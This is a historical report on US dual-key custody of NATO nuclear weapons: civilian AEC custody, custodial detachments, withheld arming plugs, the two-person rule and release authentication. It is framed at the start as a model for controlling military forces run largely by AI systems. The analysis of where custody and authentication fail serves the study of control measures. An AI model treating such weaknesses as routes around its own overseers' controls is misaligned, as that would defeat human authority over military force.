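# Dual-key custody of NATO nuclear weapons and its use as a model for controlling AI-run military forces

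## Who held the weapons, who could order their use, and who would deliver them

Under dual-key custody, the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe from the late 1950s for allied forces of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) to use in wartime. The allies owned and manned the aircraft, missiles and guns that would deliver the weapons. American personnel kept the warheads and would release them only on an authenticated American order, so a nuclear strike by an allied unit needed the agreement of two governments. The arrangement survives on a smaller scale. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 100 American bombs remained at six bases in five allied countries, some of them for delivery by the host country's aircraft.

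Dual-key custody is also a possible model for controlling a military force in which AI systems do most of the planning, command and operations. A separate custodian would hold assets that the force needs, and the force could use them only after someone else had authorized their use. How well the model transfers depends on how custody worked in NATO.

Around 1960, the ally's air force flew a squadron of F-84F or F-100 fighter-bombers from a typical allied air base with a nuclear role. The United States owned the squadron's bombs and kept most of them in a storage site where American servicemen controlled access. The ally's own troops protected the site against saboteurs, paramilitary forces and enemy attack. The ally's pilots would have dropped the bombs in a war, but they could not collect one until an order for its release reached the American detachment. On some bases, two aircraft per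 squadron stood armed and ready to go within about 15 minutes, with an American custodian in attendance. Members of Congress objected in 1960 that custody there had weakened. This description is a composite drawn from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top secret internal account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) and the fullest official record of how the arrangement grew.

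The arrangement on that base involves three roles. The custodian is the person or unit that physically holds the weapon, or a part it cannot work without. In NATO, the custodians were American. The operating force is the unit that owns and runs the aircraft, missile or gun. Here it is the ally's squadron, and the ally is the user nation. The authorizer is whoever may lawfully decide that the weapon can be used. For American weapons that is the President, whom a current Department of Defense directive describes as the sole authority for employing them.

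The President can delegate the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower did in 1956 when he authorized their use in advance for the air defense of the United States. Kristensen and colleagues note that in Europe, the President could delegate the wartime decision to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top commander, who is always an American and also commands US forces in Europe. The authorizer is therefore whoever legally holds the authority, which in a crisis might have been a general in Europe.

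Many accounts confuse two meanings of "dual-key". On some missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter, an American and an allied officer each had to turn a key before launch, an arrangement called a two-key launch. The F-84F had no second key, and an allied pilot could get the bomb only from a guarded storage site after a release order. Scholars also use "dual-key" for the arrangement as a whole, as Alberque (2026) does in *The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing*, which describes a "dual-key custodial strategy". When Congress questioned the Defense Department in 1960, it conceded that the two keys gave both countries joint control of the missile system. But it argued that possession of the warhead was a separate matter and stayed with the United States, because the American custodian had overriding control of the launch under an agreement between the governments. That argument is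 open to dispute for a missile with its warhead already fitted, but the distinction between joint control of a launch and custody, which concerns who can get at the weapon in the first place, is sound.

### The civilian custodian, 1947 to 1959

The United States had already tried separating the holder of nuclear weapons from their user within its own government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of developing, manufacturing and holding atomic weapons. The Army's Manhattan Project handed over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. From 1947, the AEC held the bombs, and the armed services would have flown them to their targets in a war. The President could order custody transferred to the military, and the services kept asking him to do so over the next twelve years.

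The services' first argument for custody was readiness. General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the services to the AEC, wrote to the Commission in November 1947 that the forces could be prepared at all times only if they had actual custody of completed weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the services' joint organization for atomic weapons, added that men who would rely on a weapon in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. In a 1948 memorandum, he emphasized unity of command most. He argued that authority should run in a straight line from the President to the units that would fight, and that a function under "two masters" could fail, more from confusion about who had to do what than from neglect.

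The AEC argued on constitutional grounds that a force of this kind belonged in civilian hands directly responsible to the President. Its technical argument was that the bombs of 1948 were complicated and needed constant inspection and testing. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the military could not do this work well enough to spot and develop improvements. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, answered the readiness argument by saying that instant access would do the services little good, since they had no experience of storing or maintaining the weapons. To address the problem of speed, Bradbury proposed a jointly developed procedure for handing the bombs over in an emergency.

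After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. In July the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and on 24 July he declared that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply to Forrestal cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing methods and the general world situation.

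Civilian custody nevertheless eroded, and how it did so matters for any scheme that depends on an independent custodian. The AEC never had enough staff to hold the weapons alone. At Site Baker, a permanent storage site, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them security troops. By 1950 the services were doing the inspection and routine maintenance under AEC supervision, so the technical argument for civilian custody lost its force. That summer, after the Korean War began, Truman let the military store bombs without their nuclear components in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the nuclear capsules in the United States. In April 1951 he agreed to transfer a small number of nuclear components too. The AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, had to telephone the White House after hearing of the military's request, and learned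 that Truman had already decided. By then at least one commissioner considered AEC custody "an empty concept".

Under terms Truman set in September 1952, the Defense Department would have custody of nuclear weapons overseas, and of as many in the United States as readiness required. Although the same department would now both hold the weapons and carry out any strike, the President still had to authorize the Secretary of Defense to use them, under whatever conditions the President chose.

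The figures below come from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) and are evidently totals for both custodians. The office warned of minor conflicts between its counts, especially for the years before 1961. The entry for 1950 is doubtful.

| Year | Weapons at end of fiscal year | Main step in custody during the calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The AEC holds the whole stockpile |
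| 1948 | 56 | Truman refuses to transfer it |
| 1949 | 169 | The AEC and the services divide the work at storage sites |
| 1950 | 198 (doubtful) | Non-nuclear components go overseas under military control |
| 1951 | 438 | The first nuclear components follow, to Guam |
| 1952 | 832 | Truman accepts military custody of overseas stocks in principle |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Eisenhower approves nuclear components for Guam and carriers |
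| 1954 | 1,630 | Eisenhower approves wide dispersal at home and abroad |
| 1955 | 2,280 | The AEC keeps custody of weapons above 600 kilotons |
| 1956 | 3,620 | Emergency transfer to the military becomes automatic |
| 1957 | 5,828 | Military officers act for the AEC at all dispersed sites |
| 1958 | 7,402 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff again ask for all dispersed weapons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The Defense Department gets them |

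The stockpile grew more than nine-hundredfold in twelve years, which would have strained a small civilian custodian regardless of the merits of civilian custody. The last stage is the most instructive, because for a while custodian and user shared the same bases. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons above 600 kilotons would stay with the AEC even after they moved to military bases. The AEC posted small detachments to guard the nuclear capsules, but these relied largely on the Defense Department's communication networks to reach their own headquarters. If a senior commander judged that an emergency required it, his crews could load the weapons into bomb bays for dispersal. Under the agreement between the two agencies, this did not count as a transfer of custody.

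The services still objected to divided custody. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the AEC in April 1956 that it served no real purpose and that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. A practice alert in June 1955 supported the services' complaint by exposing serious delays in authorizing and notifying an emergency transfer. From May 1956, the AEC's custodians were to hand over every finished weapon automatically once a defense emergency began, and the commanders of the major military commands could declare one themselves. This removed most of the custodians' purpose, because they could not check a user who could obtain the weapons by declaring an emergency. The two agencies corrected this in March 1960 for the weapons still in AEC hands. Transfer then required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or higher, with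 a code word that the AEC had distributed to its custodians and the Defense Department had distributed to the Joint Chiefs. By then the AEC held only a central reserve, which it gave up in 1966–67.

### Independent of whom?

Like the AEC's custodians, NATO's did not belong to the force that would deliver the weapons. But the AEC was independent of the military, which would use the weapons. It had its own chairman, staff and access to the President, and it could and did argue against the military's requests. The American detachments in Europe were independent of the ally but belonged to the authorizer's chain of command. They answered to the US commander in Europe, who, as SACEUR, also commanded the allied forces that were waiting for the weapons and wanted them ready in time.

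The arrangement protected against one danger, an ally taking an American bomb without permission. It was never meant to let the custodian overrule the President. It offered little protection against an American commander acting without authority, beyond requiring that the order be authentic. Lilienthal, who conceded little else, had accepted in June 1948 that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas. Nobody seems to have proposed a civilian custodian for the NATO stockpile.

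The United States applied the same split between custody and operation to some of its own forces. As late as January 1969, state National Guards manned more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States. The guardsmen were not employees of the Defense Department, so they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles. At each site, a US custodial detachment controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

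### Why the weapons went to allies

American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954 for use by American forces. The case for arming allied units as well was mainly military. NATO had failed to raise the conventional forces it had planned, and late in 1954 the Eisenhower administration decided to make nuclear weapons available to compensate. NATO's strategy came to rely on tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war, so an allied army or air force without access to them would have had little part in the battle its own commanders were planning. Alberque adds a political purpose, which was to tie the security of the United States to that of Western Europe.

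The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made the matter urgent. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended that the United States provide personnel for the custody and technical care of the weapons, as its law required. The allies would build the extra storage sites, guard them from outside and house the Americans. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said in July that Washington was studying a more radical idea, transferring custody to NATO itself. But the proposal he took to the NATO heads of government in Paris that December left custody with the United States. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, accepted it and decided to set up stocks of warheads readily available for the allies' defense.

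The stockpile plan that followed ran on a yearly cycle, and one general did much of the work as both US commander in Europe and SACEUR. As US commander, he received an allocation of weapons within the deployment program that the President had approved. As SACEUR, he divided it among strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, strikes to cut off the battlefield, the campaigns of his regional commanders and a reserve. The regional commanders planned with the numbers he gave them and sent him the plans for approval. As US commander, he then placed the weapons with American special weapons units near the forces that were to fire them. If authority to use the weapons arrived, those units would release them to the delivery forces. Until then, an allied squadron had targets and a planned share of the stockpile but no nuclear weapons of its own.

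*The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, shows that in the 1950s the governments in Bonn and Rome raised no objection to American nuclear weapons on their soil and did not ask when or how anyone might use them. It is surprising that they did not bargain over their share of control, since people later described the arrangement as shared.

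### The law and three kinds of agreement

Congress had replaced the 1946 Act with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 91b kept the President's power to have the AEC deliver weapons to the Defense Department. Section 92 prohibited anyone else, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. This prohibition is the legal basis for the arrangement. Because an ally could not possess the weapon in peacetime, Americans had to keep possession of it, even on the ally's own base.

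The prohibition depends on who possesses the weapon, but the officials who had to apply it worked with the term "custody." In 1960 the Defense Department used the two words interchangeably, though they do not obviously mean the same thing. If an American sentry stood next to a bomb mounted under an allied aircraft, officials might consider the bomb to be in American custody, while a lawyer could reasonably say that the ally possessed it, or that both countries did.

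Amendments to the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 widened what the United States could share with allies. The executive branch had asked for power to give them the non-nuclear parts of weapons and weapons systems, along with nuclear material and submarine reactors for military use, and to exchange design information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the field, attached limits. In effect, only Britain could receive detailed cooperation on weapons design. Military agreements for cooperation had to be submitted to Congress for sixty days, during which the two houses could reject them. The United States still could not transfer complete weapons or their nuclear components. Defense officials had also assured the committee that those components would be kept separate from the aircraft or missiles that would carry them, but this promise was later broken when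 aircraft stood on alert with nuclear weapons loaded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later added an international rule, which its American and Soviet drafters wrote so that NATO's existing arrangements could continue.

Under the Act, the United States has three kinds of agreement with each user nation, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A cooperation agreement governs the exchange of atomic information. A stockpile agreement covers the introduction, storage, custody, security, safety and release of the weapons. A service-level agreement, made between the two countries' armed services, contains detailed instructions for carrying out the stockpile agreement. The texts of the service-level agreements are highly classified, but several code names are public: Pine Cone for Belgium, Toy Chest for the Netherlands, Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy.

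According to a State Department memorandum of 28 February 1961, the stockpile agreement did not explain how the United States would keep control of the weapons. The typical text stated only that custody would be "the responsibility of the United States", which would assign personnel for the purpose. The ally provided storage sites, guards and aircraft, but the agreement did not oblige the United States to hand over any weapons. It referred to what would happen "when the weapons are released by appropriate authority" and set no time or condition for release.

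The military's technical agreements contained the working rules of custody, and the diplomats had not seen them. The State Department began pressing for details after Congress questioned its representatives about custody. General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, objected to a State Department inspection of the bases, and the department's official got no farther than Paris. The Defense Department did not send copies of the agreements until 30 January 1961, more than three years after the Paris decision. Soon afterwards, it wrote that military commanders were responsible for custody overseas through its own chain of command.

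The memorandum set out three options for the State Department. It could drop out once the basic agreement was signed, insist on reading every technical agreement, or visit sample sites from time to time. The drafter thought that reading the agreements would achieve little, because the techniques for controlling a warhead mounted on its delivery vehicle had become so sophisticated that nobody could judge an arrangement without seeing it. He favored visits, and expected that without them the military's wish for readiness would keep eroding the rules. He also observed that the State Department was the only fully civilian agency still involved. In Europe, no one had taken over the AEC's old role as an outside party with its own people on site.

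Congress had a similar difficulty. It could reject cooperation agreements, but not the stockpile agreements that put weapons within an ally's reach. At the end of 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee found that the United States had made stockpile agreements with some allies before any cooperation agreement was in force.

### "An act of force"

The treaties contained little about custody, so a working rule defined it in practice. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records that the United States had to control access so that anyone without proper authorization would need "an act of force" to obtain a weapon or information about it.

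This definition improved on earlier usage. In May 1948, the services' representatives defined custody for the AEC as six duties: accounting for the weapons, protecting them in storage, inspecting them, repairing them, and making them available for training and for scientific study. None of these duties involved keeping the weapons from the people who were meant to use them, which became the center of the later definition. That definition is also stricter than it first appears, because custody fails if someone can obtain a bomb without force, whether with a forged order or through a door that a guard forgot to lock. The custodian therefore needed both guards and a reliable way to tell a true order from a false one.

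The rule sets no minimum for how much force the custodian must be able to resist, or for how long. A sentry whom two men could overpower meets it, and so does a vault surrounded by a company of infantry. Nor does it require that a stolen weapon be useless to the thief. Protection was weakest against the ally itself, because the user nation supplied the guards against outside attack. The armed men closest to the weapons, and most likely to outnumber the Americans, therefore served the government that custody was supposed to exclude. In 1960 the Defense Department described the barrier as the need to both use force and breach an international agreement. This was realistic, since an ally that seized the weapons would have wrecked its relations with the country that protected it. But that part of the barrier was political, and would have been weakest during a coup or in a war the ally was losing.

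A companion rule, in tension with the first, required that custody be consistent with short reaction times. The Department had set no minimum standard for how commanders should reconcile the two on quick-reaction weapons. Commanders proposed the arrangements, and the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense were to review them. The Department's one principle was that, wherever readiness allowed, the custodian should remove at least one essential component, such as the plug that armed the warhead, and keep it apart from the weapon until an authenticated order arrived. A thief who then overpowered the sentry at the aircraft would have had a bomb that could not detonate. The detachment often could not remove a component from weapons that had to be ready within minutes. Until coded locks arrived in the 1960s, a thief could have seized such a weapon in usable form with only enough force to get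 past the Americans on duty.

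## What the American custodial detachments did

The President had to approve the dispersal of American nuclear weapons abroad before they could go to storage sites for allied units. He did so through a yearly program, and from April 1962 Kennedy reserved for himself the decision on any further dispersals for allied forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff scheduled the shipments. When the weapons arrived, the custodial detachments of the American special weapons units took charge of them. A detachment stored and maintained its weapons, accompanied them whenever they moved, and controlled their mounting on the ally's aircraft, missiles or guns.

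Deliveries had to wait until the ally had finished the storage site. Early in 1961, many battlefield and air defense weapons made for use overseas were still in AEC custody in the United States because the sites abroad were unfinished or the political arrangements incomplete. From 1965, the military could place weapons meant for an allied unit with American forces until the ally was ready. Once a site opened, the detachment depended on its hosts for many everyday needs. The service-level agreements divided responsibility for barracks, family housing, food, access roads, transport and communications.

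Allied troops guarded the outside of the site, while armed Americans inside guarded the weapons and decided who could approach them. The allied guard needed enough men to hold off an assault. The American guard could be much smaller because its job was to keep anyone from reaching a weapon through a trick, a favor or an oversight.

American technicians checked and serviced the weapons inside the storage site and sent back to the United States any that needed more work than the site could handle. Allied technicians therefore had no routine reason to open one. This helped protect information about the weapons, which the custody rule also covered. A congressional subcommittee that toured the bases in late 1960 found that allied crews had received little or no Restricted Data, the legally protected information about weapon design and use. In some cases Washington had shared the data, but the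 ally's own higher authorities had withheld or delayed it. The subcommittee wondered whether the crews could do their job without it.

The detachments' work varied with the weapon. In May 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told NATO's defense ministers that the United States had over 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe: 2,400 for tactical missiles, 1,240 bombs, 990 air defense weapons, 975 artillery shells and 340 demolition charges. A bomb would stay on its air base until a pilot took off with it. Artillery shells and demolition charges would have to travel with troops in the field, and the custodians with them.

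### The parts the Americans kept back

Guards offered less protection once a crew had taken a weapon out of the storehouse and mounted it on an ally's missile, so the Defense Department relied on withholding components. In 1960 it described this procedure to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for units that could expect several hours' warning of an attack, such as those with Honest John, Lacrosse and Corporal missiles or the 8-inch howitzer, a heavy gun.

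1. In normal peacetime conditions, the warheads and shells stayed in storage, apart from the missiles and guns.
2. In an advanced state of alert, crews could mate the weapon with its delivery vehicle, but only on the specific authority of the responsible US commander, who for NATO was the US commander in Europe.
3. While the weapon was mated, the American custodian kept a part without which it could not detonate, and held that part separately.
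4. When an order to use the weapon arrived, the custodian authenticated it and then inserted the part.

The part the custodian kept depended on the weapon's design. For older weapons, he kept a removable capsule of nuclear material, without which the weapon could not produce a nuclear explosion. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons contained their nuclear material permanently, so he kept an arming plug instead.

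The change of design weakened the protection. Unlike an older weapon stolen without its capsule, a sealed-pit weapon stolen without its plug still contained its nuclear core, which a thief with enough time and expertise could try to exploit. The plug worked best against quick, unauthorized use by the crew, which was the main worry on an ally's launcher. The plug also fell short of the 1958 assurance to Congress about keeping nuclear components separate, since a sealed-pit warhead carried those components onto the launcher.

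Units with Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles could not follow the four steps, because the missiles were effective only if some were always on their launchers with warheads fitted. The Americans at these units kept control of the warhead's arming plug, the rocket motor's igniters and their closure plugs, and the firing console. The table shows what each control prevented and how the need for speed affected it.

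| American control | What it prevented | Effect of the need for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the warhead in guarded storage | The crew could not mount it, and a thief had to get into the storage site | Crews had to give this up for any weapon that stood ready on its launcher or aircraft |
| Requiring a specific order before mating | A nervous local commander could not bring the weapons out on his own judgment | For alert units, a standing authorization took the place of an order in the crisis |
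| Keeping the capsule or arming plug | A mated or stolen weapon could not detonate | Nike Hercules custodians still kept the plug; those on Thor and Jupiter missiles kept no such part |
| Keeping the motor igniters and closure plugs | The missile could not leave its launcher | The Americans could keep these on Nike Hercules despite its alert role |
| Controlling the firing console | The crew could not launch a missile that was otherwise ready | This cost little time, and Thor and Jupiter depended on a similar control over the launch |

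The igniters and the console protected only against a launch. A warhead removed from its missile needed neither, so only the arming plug and the guards protected against theft.

The strength of custody depended on how long it took to put a withheld part back, which depended on the weapon's engineering. Weapons that had to be ready sooner did not always have weaker custody. Nike Hercules had to be ready sooner than the Honest John, yet its custodians controlled more of the parts needed to fire it. On the Thor and Jupiter, the Defense Department judged that removing a vital part would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe. For fighter-bombers on 15-minute alert, control rested mainly on a custodian beside the aircraft.

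The steps for slower weapons also had a weakness unrelated to engineering. Mating the warheads early, during a period of tension, gained time for the operating force but gave up the protection of the storage site just when a mistake was most likely. After that, control depended mostly on the withheld part. SACEUR could likewise authorize loading more bombs onto strike aircraft temporarily when tension rose.

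### Custody in the field

Custody was hardest to maintain for weapons that had to leave the base before anyone had decided to use them, such as atomic demolition munitions, which were nuclear charges that troops would place in the path of an invading army. In April 1970 the Defense Department asked Nixon to approve, in principle, a program under which allied teams would handle these charges with American custodians attached. The Department acknowledged that the charges posed particular control problems. They would be useful only if placed early and well forward, and a commander about to lose one to the enemy would press for permission to detonate it.

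American guidelines for the charges already in Europe were meant to relieve that pressure. Military planners were not to assume that release would be approved. Troops who placed a charge ahead of the main battle position had to arrange for its rapid evacuation in case no political decision came in time. The President, or whoever held his authority, could approve emplacement and firing together, or emplacement alone and decide about firing later. The custodian's duties ended only when the approval to fire arrived.

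An allied team might therefore have carried a nuclear charge to a bridge, put it in place and waited there with an American who still had custody of it. The proposal also required a combination lock on every charge, so the team could not have detonated it until they had permission and the charge was unlocked. The custodian would have been at his most exposed there, far from any storage site and among troops who might soon have to retreat.

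### Federal custodians at National Guard sites

The custodial detachments at National Guard missile sites in the United States did similar work. In January 1969 the Army National Guard had 44 Nike Hercules batteries in the continental United States and six in Hawaii. Because the guardsmen worked for their states, active-duty soldiers, about six at each site, held the arming plugs and controlled the transfer and movement of the warheads. Active Army commanders had continuous operational control of the Guard units. In a surprise attack or a declared air defense emergency, a designated commander could release the warheads by sending authenticated orders to both the Guard unit's commander and the custodians, so the custodians did not have to rely on the Guard to relay the order.

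The arrangement ended for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked. On 1 January 1969, a new law made the Guard's full-time technicians federal employees, and in February the Joint Chiefs asked to transfer custody to them. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard asked how much money this would save, how to show that safety and control would not suffer, and what would happen if the technicians joined a union. The Joint Chiefs replied that the transfer would save about $2.2 million a year and put the release of the arming plugs under a single chain of command. They saw no real problem with unions, because the law prohibited federal employees from striking. Nixon approved the change in February 1970, a month before postal workers across the country went on strike despite that prohibition. The transfer freed about 280 soldiers for other duties.

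Under the new policy, the senior technician on duty controlled access at each site. The policy kept an adapted form of the rule about an act of force, under which anyone seizing a warhead would have to use force against a technician, and therefore against the federal government. The Army kept several safeguards. Only active-duty officers could release the weapons, technicians had to keep the arming plugs under guard at all other times, and outside agencies inspected the units. An agreement with each state's governor had to specify that the technicians answered only to the federal chain of command in their custodial duties.

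On paper little had changed, but the custodian now belonged to the unit that would fire the missile, worked alongside its crew every day and served under its officers in everything except custody. A unit that wanted to misuse its warheads now needed the cooperation of one of its own members, whereas before 1970 it would have had to overcome or deceive soldiers from another organization. The decision was defensible, because the danger of an American state's guardsmen seizing nuclear warheads was probably small. But the legal test of custody could not reflect the custodian's loss of independence, because it depended only on who employed the custodian.

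The Air Force next planned custodial teams for the Air National Guard, which was taking over squadrons armed with the Genie, a nuclear rocket for use against bombers. Each of three bases would have 11 security police and two maintenance technicians to control the entrances to the storage, alert and loading areas and take charge of convoys. In June 1970 the Joint Chiefs proposed giving the work to Guard technicians instead, arguing that the commander responsible for the mission would then control everything he needed to carry it out. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird refused that December because the savings were too small. A year later the Chiefs submitted a larger estimate, in which 50 technicians would replace 100 airmen and save about $403,000 a year, with further savings as more squadrons joined. Nixon approved the change in October 1972.

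Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act protected the NATO detachments from this kind of cost-cutting. The President could entrust warheads to Guard technicians once an act of Congress had made them federal employees, but he could not entrust them to Belgian or Turkish airmen without a change in the law on foreign possession.

### The two-person rule

The 1960 rules for weapons on alert aircraft referred to a single American custodian. Kristensen and colleagues likewise describe the Cold War practice as keeping at least one American with the weapon at all times, including during transport and after loading. A lone custodian is a weak point even inside a well-fenced site, because he may be disloyal, someone may threaten him or his family, or he may make a mistake that nobody else is there to notice.

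The American services now guard against this with the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. A sentry who cannot tell an arming plug from a test connector could miss such an act even while watching a technician's every movement.

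Under the two-person rule, a disloyal custodian has to recruit his partner or overpower him. Recruiting is risky because the partner may report the approach. Someone trying to coerce a custodian has to control two people at once. Suppose that one custodian in a thousand would misuse his access. If the services pair people at random and their loyalties are independent, both members would be willing to do so in only one pair in a million. Real partners are less independent because they train together, live under the same pressures, and may be friends. A sergeant may also be able to talk a private into looking away.

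The two-person rule also doesn't prevent an error that both people share. Two custodians will open the vault together if they receive the same forged order or obey the same commander acting without authority. Both can belong to the same detachment and answer to the same superior, whereas in a two-key launch the second officer served another government.

Screening is meant to reduce the chance that either person is unreliable. Under a 2025 change to *AFMAN 21-203* (2024), the U.S. Air Force's manual on accounting for nuclear weapons, commanders appoint by name the people who may receive custody of a weapon during an operational transport. Those people must be American military personnel or Defense Department civilians, hold a suitable security clearance and be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors people who work with nuclear weapons for medical, personal and behavioral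 problems. An allied officer therefore cannot sign for a bomb in transit, even on his own base.

### Munitions support squadrons and their vaults

The US Air Force's munitions support squadrons are the direct successors of the Cold War detachments. They work at bases where the host country's own aircraft would deliver American bombs: Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Volkel in the Netherlands, Büchel in Germany and Ghedi in Italy. *United States Air Forces in Europe*, an undated GlobalSecurity.org profile that still lists a former site in Greece, gives their normal strength as 125 to 150 people. That is many more than the six soldiers at a National Guard missile site, although a squadron looks after only a few shelters' worth of bombs.

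The 702nd squadron in Germany had about 140 military and civilian personnel, including communications, support and security staff as well as munitions specialists, according to an undated report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. During a NATO evaluation, they worked in mixed teams with their German counterparts to prepare all the required aircraft and control access to the secure area. The host nation still provides much of the guard force. An Air Force review covered by the same magazine found that host nations often used conscripts who served only nine months. It also found that many American munitions airmen had no backup in their posts, a particular problem because the work requires two qualified people at a time.

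The American custodians might never have to perform their main task, so inspectors had to test them in other ways. Kristensen (2005), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, describes a schedule from the 1990s under which most squadrons were inspected every year. Inspections were due every six months at two sites in Turkey and one in Greece, where tours lasted only a year and annual inspectors could have met an almost entirely new staff each time. The inspectors had reason to be concerned, because most squadron commanders were newly appointed and had never commanded at that level. Staff who handled emergency action messages, the coded orders through which a release would come, were also arriving at their command posts untrained. Until 1998, NATO had no procedure for following the nuclear readiness of the US Air Force units committed to it. In March of that year, its military headquarters asked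 the Air Force for summaries of the units' evaluations.

The greatest physical change is in storage. Around 1960 most bombs were in a separate, guarded compound, and crews would have had to bring them across the base to the aircraft. The bombs are now in vaults beneath the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. Each vault is a platform that an elevator lowers into the concrete, and it can hold up to four bombs. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Kleine Brogel, Volkel and Büchel each have 11 shelters with vaults, enough for 44 bombs per base, though the actual number is much smaller. The storage system also includes the command and communications software needed to unlock the weapons. Technicians can service a bomb at its shelter using special maintenance trucks.

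The vault reduces the conflict between custody and readiness. In 1960, a bomb that had to be available within minutes had to be loaded on the aircraft, where only a custodian stood between it and the crew. A bomb in a vault is a few meters from the aircraft but still locked away. Spreading the stock over several shelters also makes it less likely that one attack or accident will affect all of it. But the vault puts American weapons in buildings on the ally's flight line, so the squadron must control access to several shelters instead of one fenced compound.

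Kristensen and colleagues describe the squadron at Kleine Brogel as responsible for the bombs' physical security and maintenance, and for transferring custody to the host air force if directed. In a war, the hand-over would begin with an order to the squadron's command post. Once the staff there had authenticated it, the Americans would raise the vault and unlock the weapon, and the combined teams would load it onto the ally's aircraft. Custody would then pass to the host air force, after which the squadron would have no physical means of stopping the flight.

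## How a weapon was released, and how an ally could refuse

An order to hand over a weapon would probably have begun with a request from a general who was losing a battle. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, reconstructs the procedure from declassified records that run to the mid-1980s. NATO kept it vague on purpose, and accounts from the time differ in detail, but together they give roughly this sequence for the 1970s and early 1980s:

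1. SACEUR would prepare the governments. General Bernard Rogers, who held the post in 1982, told the Senate that he would first send an early notification to get political leaders thinking about permission, and then a warning that a request was close.
2. He would send the request itself to NATO headquarters, to every ally's defense minister, and to the United States and Britain as the nuclear powers, all at the same time.
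3. The allies would consult if there was time. Governments would give their views in the North Atlantic Council or the Defence Planning Committee, where the allies met without France after 1966. The Secretary General would pass those views to Washington and London, while the British Prime Minister spoke directly to the President and the West German Chancellor.
4. The President would decide whether to release American weapons and inform SACEUR, the allied governments and the Council.
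5. The order would go down two chains of command. The American chain led through the US commander in Europe to the custodial detachment, and the NATO chain led from SACEUR through his regional commanders to the allied squadron or battery.
6. The custodian would authenticate the order. He would then hand over the weapon or, if it was already mounted, enable it.
7. The ally's crew would deliver it.

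All this took time. During WINTEX-75, a 1975 NATO exercise, American officials worried about how long the warnings and requests took to reach headquarters and the capitals. Kristensen and colleagues quote the Australian strategist Desmond Ball, who wrote in 1989 that it was hard to imagine a decision-making process more complex than NATO's or less capable of working in time.

NATO also practiced the political steps less realistically than the military ones. In most exercises, the people playing the politicians were military staff, or officials who would not have made the decision in a real crisis. According to an American assessment of the 1977 exercise, players tended to skip the "weighty decisions involved in getting 15 nations simultaneously to go to war". There is therefore better evidence that the chain could carry out an order than that governments could have agreed on one.

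### What authentication proves

The custodian only had to establish that the order was genuine. To authenticate an order, the recipient generally checks a code in the message against one he already holds under guard. From 1960, the AEC's custodians and the Joint Chiefs both held a code word, which was a simple version of this method.

A matching code shows that the sender had access to the secret. If only the authorized chain of command has the secret, the order came from that chain, and the custodian can rule out a forgery or an unauthorized request from an allied officer. But a match can't show that the President himself made the decision, since an officer with access to the codes could send an identical order. It also can't show whether the decision was wise or whether the reasons for it were true.

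Staff officers could slant the reasons for a request well before an order reached the custodian. Michaels cites a participant in Fallex 68, a NATO exercise in 1968, who saw staff officers trying to make the military situation in their requests look desperate enough to win approval. If the President had believed such a request, the custodian would have received a genuine order. Only the governments and the President could have questioned the reasons, and they depended heavily on the commanders for their picture of the battle. NATO's Military Committee, its senior body of military advisers, wanted a larger part in these decisions, but in 1974 the allies reaffirmed that the major commanders, who would also be making the requests, had primary responsibility for military advice on possible nuclear use.

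Asking the custodian to fill this gap would have made little sense. He knew less about the war than anyone else in the chain. If he could have refused a genuine order because he doubted it, the President's decision would have depended on a junior officer's opinion.

### SACEUR's two roles and delegation in advance

SACEUR was also the US commander in Europe, so he answered both to the President, who released the weapons, and to NATO, which was to direct their use. General Maxwell Taylor, the President's military adviser and soon to be chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the theory to Kennedy in July 1962. The President would release the weapons to the US commander in Europe, who would use them through American and allied forces as the Council or the NATO governments directed. Taylor added that nobody had officially defined how the Council would reach such a decision. It was therefore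 unclear whether a presidential release alone gave SACEUR the authority to use the weapons.

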